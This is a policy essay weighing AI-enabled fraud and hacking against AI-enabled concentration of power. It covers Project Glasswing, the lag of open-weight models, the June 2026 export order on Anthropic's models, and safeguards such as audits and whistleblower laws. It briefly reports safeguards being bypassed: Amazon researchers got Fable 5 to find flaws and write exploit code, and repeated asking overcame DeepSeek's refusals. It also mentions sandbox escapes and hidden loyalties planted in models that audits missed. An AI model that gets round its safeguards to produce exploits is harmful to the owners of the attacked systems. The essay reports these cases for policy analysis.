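Trends are also hard to interpret. If the number of recorded deepfake scams doubles in a year, there may be twice as many scams, or journalists may be reporting a larger share of them. A database also can't give a success rate unless someone counts the failed attempts, which rarely make the news.

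Incident records are still useful because one well-documented case is enough to prove that a misuse is possible outside a laboratory. The details can also show what AI did, what people still had to do and where the scheme failed. The cases Anthropic published did this for break-ins.

We can learn almost nothing about the probability of a very rare event from the fact that it hasn't happened yet. If an AI-enabled coup had a 0.2% chance of happening each year, there would be a 98% chance of seeing none in ten years. It would take about 1,500 years without a coup to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 0.2%, even assuming that the chance stayed the same as AI changed.

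### One comparison under every method

A simple invented comparison shows why the methods disagree. Suppose AI-assisted fraud is certain to cost $20 billion every year. Suppose also that a seizure of power would cost $10 trillion and has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year. Multiplying the cost by the probability gives the expected loss:

- fraud: 100% × $20 billion = $20 billion a year
- seizure of power: 0.2% × $10 trillion = $20 billion a year

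Fraud and the coup are exactly equal on this measure, but not on the others. The workshop's formula would put fraud first, because a coup is so hard to carry out. An incident database would contain many cases of fraud and no coups. In the survey, experts would give the coup about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They would give fraud either 100% or zero, depending on whether each expert added up the annual losses.

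Expected loss seems the fairest of these measures, because it takes account of both size and probability. But the ranking depends on the yearly chance of a coup, which nobody can measure. Fraud has twice the expected loss of a coup if that chance is 0.1%, but only half if it is 0.4%. Observation can't show which rate is right within a useful time, because the chance of 20 years without a coup is 98% at the lower rate and 92% at the higher.

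The survey doesn't settle the order either, because the result depends on how much each catastrophe is assumed to cost. An 18.0% chance over five years is about 3.9% a year, almost 20 times the 0.2% in the example. If every catastrophe from power centralisation cost $10 trillion, the expected loss would be about $390 billion a year, far more than the fraud. But at $100 billion each, the lowest financial loss that counted as catastrophic, it would be about $3.9 billion a year, far less than the fraud.

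The $10 trillion figure is no easier to defend than the probability. If a dictatorship costs the public $1 trillion a year, the total is $10 trillion over ten years, but $100 trillion if AI helps the regime last a hundred. At $100 trillion, a yearly chance of 0.02% is enough for the expected loss to match that from fraud. How long such a regime would last is one of the main disagreements among researchers. Many people would also object to putting any price on losing the right to vote, or would give extra weight to a loss that nobody can undo.

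Measuring fraud by total dollars lost has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the total doesn't show how much each victim was harmed. Taking $2,000 from each of ten million people adds up to $20 billion, and so does charging 200 million people an extra $100. But the first will ruin some of its victims, while most victims of the second may never notice.

Even a reliable ranking of dangers wouldn't show where to spend money, because that also depends on how easy each risk is to reduce. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts about this. The workshop's organisers did consider it, and suggested that the best targets might be crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to stop, such as attacks with driverless vehicles. The barriers that cities already use against ordinary cars would work against those too.

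In the invented comparison, a programme that prevented 5% of the fraud would save $1 billion a year, and auditors could check whether it had worked. A programme that cut the chance of a coup from 0.2% to 0.1% would be worth ten times as much, but nobody could confirm that it had worked.

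## Measures that lower one risk and raise another

Restricting the strongest AI models to a few companies and officials can keep criminals from using them, but it gives those few abilities that nobody else can match. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this conflict in its profile of extreme power concentration. Catastrophic misuse of biological weapons would be much less likely if only one group had dangerous AI, but it might then be impossible to remove that group from power.

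Developers can publish a model's weights, sell access and monitor their customers, or restrict the model to chosen defenders. A government can also decide who gets to use it.

| Who gets the model | What becomes less likely | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone (open weights) | Economic capture, a coup that relies on exclusive access | Fraud, break-ins, stalking |
| Paying customers, whom the developer monitors | Large campaigns of fraud or extortion | Surveillance through customers' records |
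| Defenders whom the developer chooses | Break-ins through those defenders' software | Economic capture by the developer and its partners |
| Anyone the government approves | Criminal use, a seizure of power by a company | A seizure of power by officials, punishment of companies they dislike |

Developers and the US government tried all four in 2026, mostly because of fears about hacking.

### How long a restriction lasts

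Restricting a model keeps its abilities from criminals only until an open-weight model catches up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured this delay for hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

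The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them and nobody was defending the networks.

Safeguards did little to restrict the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help build working attacks on software.

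In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the open model GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in hacking. In May, it had found an average lag of four months in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, which would make open models look better than they are. Half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for hacking, but the true lag could be a few months longer.

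Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, one would match it in October or November, but AISI warned that open models might not repeat such a large jump on the usual schedule. Closed models also keep improving, and by November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Open weights therefore limit how far everyone else falls behind, but they don't remove the leaders' advantage.

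### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic used its head start to let defenders search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and seven other organisations as launch partners, and says over 40 more got access to Mythos Preview. In June the company began adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Techzine reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

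Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such tools. Two hundred organisations are at most about one in a thousand of them. Glasswing still protects people well beyond its partner organisations, because many of the partners maintain widely used software.

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

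The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

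The 217 fixes can't be the total for the whole project, because Mozilla alone made more. Anthropic also says it misses some unannounced repairs. But if 217 is roughly the number of fixes to open-source software, maintainers fixed about 31 flaws a month. At that rate, the 530 serious flaws reported by May would take 17 months to repair, far longer than the head start.

Anthropic also holds a list of more than 30,000 possible security flaws that it hasn't made public, in addition to the 7,349 that it has. Some of the unpublished findings are duplicates or mistakes, but a thief or a government that obtained the rest could break into a great many systems without needing Mythos.

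### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its next model. The public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards against using it for hacking, and a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. This was a promising compromise, because it shared most of the model's abilities widely and restricted only the most dangerous ones.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code to exploit one.

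Access changed several times within a month.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| April to early June | Mythos Preview: Anthropic and about 50 organisations, with about 150 more joining from June |
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: no customers, though presumably Anthropic's American staff |
| 26 to 30 June | Mythos 5: US organisations that the government had approved, and Anthropic's staff. Fable 5: still no customers |
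| From 1 July | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: the approved US organisations, while Anthropic discussed adding others with the government |

The order probably did little to stop criminals. Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could write the same attack code. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it's right, hackers could have used another model. Meanwhile, some defenders lost their best tool for two weeks.

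To get the order lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before a broad release. This made officials another small group with early access to the strongest models.

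The episode also affected OpenAI, which initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Officials approved a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models but didn't publish it.

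### When permission becomes power

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework amounts to licensing without clear rules. It says a president could secretly give the latest models to one party's campaign before an election and not to the other's. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Both examples are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

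Critics on the right have similar worries. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand concessions from companies that can't earn money until it approves their models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the system involuntary. This criticism is more convincing because political opponents agree on it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the defence department, but this is a guess about motives.

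The June executive order that led to the framework says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy publication, expected courts to block any permit system without a basis in statute. But the Commerce Department based its order on existing export law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented, because the department had long advised that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it. One customer sued. The government lifted the export order after 18 days, which left very little time for a court to rule.

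Strict licensing can also protect established companies. Suppose approval costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and delays. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. AEI, a free-market think tank, fears that licensing would become a "competitive moat" around established companies. A company could also report flaws in a competitor's model to delay it. There is no evidence that Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and also makes its own, had this motive.

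Licensing is still useful because someone should be able to stop the release of a model that really would help thousands of people hack hospitals. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that the government must disclose and courts can review. That would keep most of the protection and make favouritism harder to hide, but it would protect less against foreign open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the current framework doesn't cover open models at all.

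### Monitoring the users

Anthropic found extortionists and spies by monitoring its customers, and closed their accounts. To catch romance scams as well, a company would have to follow conversations for weeks, and it would then have a record of which users are lonely, in debt or angry with the government.

A government could use those records without building its own surveillance system. Anthropic has promised to notify officials when it finds significant patterns of misuse, which makes sense when it finds a ransomware gang. But a ruler could redefine misuse to include organising an illegal protest, and similar software could then search for the organisers.

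Companies can reduce this danger by looking only for a short, published list of crimes, deleting records quickly and demanding a court order before handing over anything else. Each limit will let some criminals through. If a scam takes eight weeks and the company deletes conversations after 30 days, its software will never check the friendly opening messages and the request for money together.

People can avoid monitoring altogether by running an open-weight model on their own computers, which protects dissidents and fraudsters equally. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its CEO, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster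 than a hospital can.

### Losses today or losses nobody can undo

People who put present losses first point out that fraud victims are losing their savings now, and that researchers can check whether a remedy works. They worry that officials can use a frightening but uncertain danger to justify almost any expansion of their own power. 80,000 Hours partly supports this caution. It says nobody yet knows what works against extreme power concentration, that badly executed plans could backfire, and that most people should keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly.

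Those who prioritise preventing irreversible losses reply that a society can compensate fraud victims and improve its banks, but may never recover from a successful coup. 80,000 Hours points out that if one government controlled the whole world, no foreign rival could bring it down. Prevention is also neglected. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on it and one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

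Whether lock-in deserves extra weight depends partly on whether the estimate already includes the harm from every year a dictatorship might last. If it does, multiplying the total because the dictatorship lasts so long would count the same harm twice.

However, losing the ability to correct mistakes is a separate harm. Suppose a policy has an even chance of gaining or losing a country $10 billion a year, and the country will find out which after one year. If it can reverse a bad policy then, the average gain over ten years is $45 billion (half of a $100 billion gain minus half of a $10 billion loss). If it can't, the average gain is zero. The ability to reverse this one policy is therefore worth $45 billion, and lock-in would remove that ability for every policy at once.

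The argument also needs evidence that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. They stress that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't establish the later ones. For example, a coup might succeed but the regime collapse ten years later.

This greatly affects the expected loss. Suppose, as in the invented comparison with fraud, that a coup has a 0.2% chance of happening each year. If one coup in ten led to a permanent regime that cost the public $100 trillion, the expected loss from permanent regimes would be $20 billion a year, the same as from the fraud. If only one in a hundred did, it would be $2 billion a year.

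Irreversibility also counts against some ways of spreading power. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, whereas the US government reversed its June order in less than three weeks. When the evidence is weak, a restriction with an expiry date is therefore easier to defend than publishing a dangerous model or giving one group permanent control of it.

### Whether today's crimes help tomorrow's rulers

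If crime led to concentrated power, fighting crime would reduce both dangers, and the two sides would have less to argue about. But criminals' profits are unlikely to give them that much power. All the ransoms that gangs collected in 2025 came to less than 0.3% of what six technology companies committed to investment that year.

A more worrying risk is that hackers could steal an unreleased model's weights, or secretly alter a model during training, and sell the result to someone who wanted power. A criminal has already tried and failed to access an unreleased Claude model.

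Fear of crime may be the most important connection between these risks. The US government took control of who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared hacking. This gave officials practice in deciding who gets the best AI and companies practice in obeying. A wave of serious attacks would make stricter controls easier to justify, and a future government could keep them after the attacks had stopped. Reducing crime would remove that excuse, but it would help only if the methods didn't give officials lasting new powers.

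### Measures with fewer drawbacks

Repairing software helps keep out extortionists, spies and coup plotters who want to hack an army's machines, and it doesn't require anyone to watch users. It also doesn't always require a restricted AI model. According to Anthropic, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They were faster than open-source projects largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

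Funding those volunteers might therefore do more good than finding more flaws. For Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Some of the credits will pay for writing repairs, but someone who knows the software still has to check and publish each repair.

Epoch AI's researchers gave the AI model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Developers should therefore keep the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it as short as possible.

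Payment checks can stop fraud and, by delaying transfers, make extortion harder to profit from. A bank using Anthropic's Mythos Preview detected and stopped a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic reported this single case to promote its product, so the FBI's record of freezing stolen transfers is better evidence. But checks also give banks some power over their customers, which a government could use against protesters. A delay that ends automatically after a day or two is much harder to abuse than a freeze with no time limit.

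Independent audits help against both dangerous products and dangerous owners, because they can show whether a model's safeguards work and, with enough access, might reveal a hidden loyalty. The evidence for them is mixed. Bias audits led Amsterdam to abandon its welfare fraud system, but audits of AI models have often missed loyalties that researchers planted. In the case of Glasswing, an outside count by VulnCheck drew public attention to how few fixes Anthropic had recorded.

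An auditor also has to be independent of the government. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extraordinarily strong. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restrictions on the model. Using several auditors, including some that neither the company nor the government pays, would make it harder for either to control the findings.

Employees can report things no auditor is allowed to see. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told journalists about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, but offers no evidence of how much it would help.

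A simple calculation suggests that protecting whistleblowers could make it much more likely that someone reports a plot. If 20 people know about the plot and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If better protection raises each person's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one reports it rises to 99%. But if AI does most of the work and only three people know, the same protection raises that chance from 14% to only 49%. Whistleblower laws will therefore work best if companies and governments adopt them before AI has replaced most of the people who might speak up.
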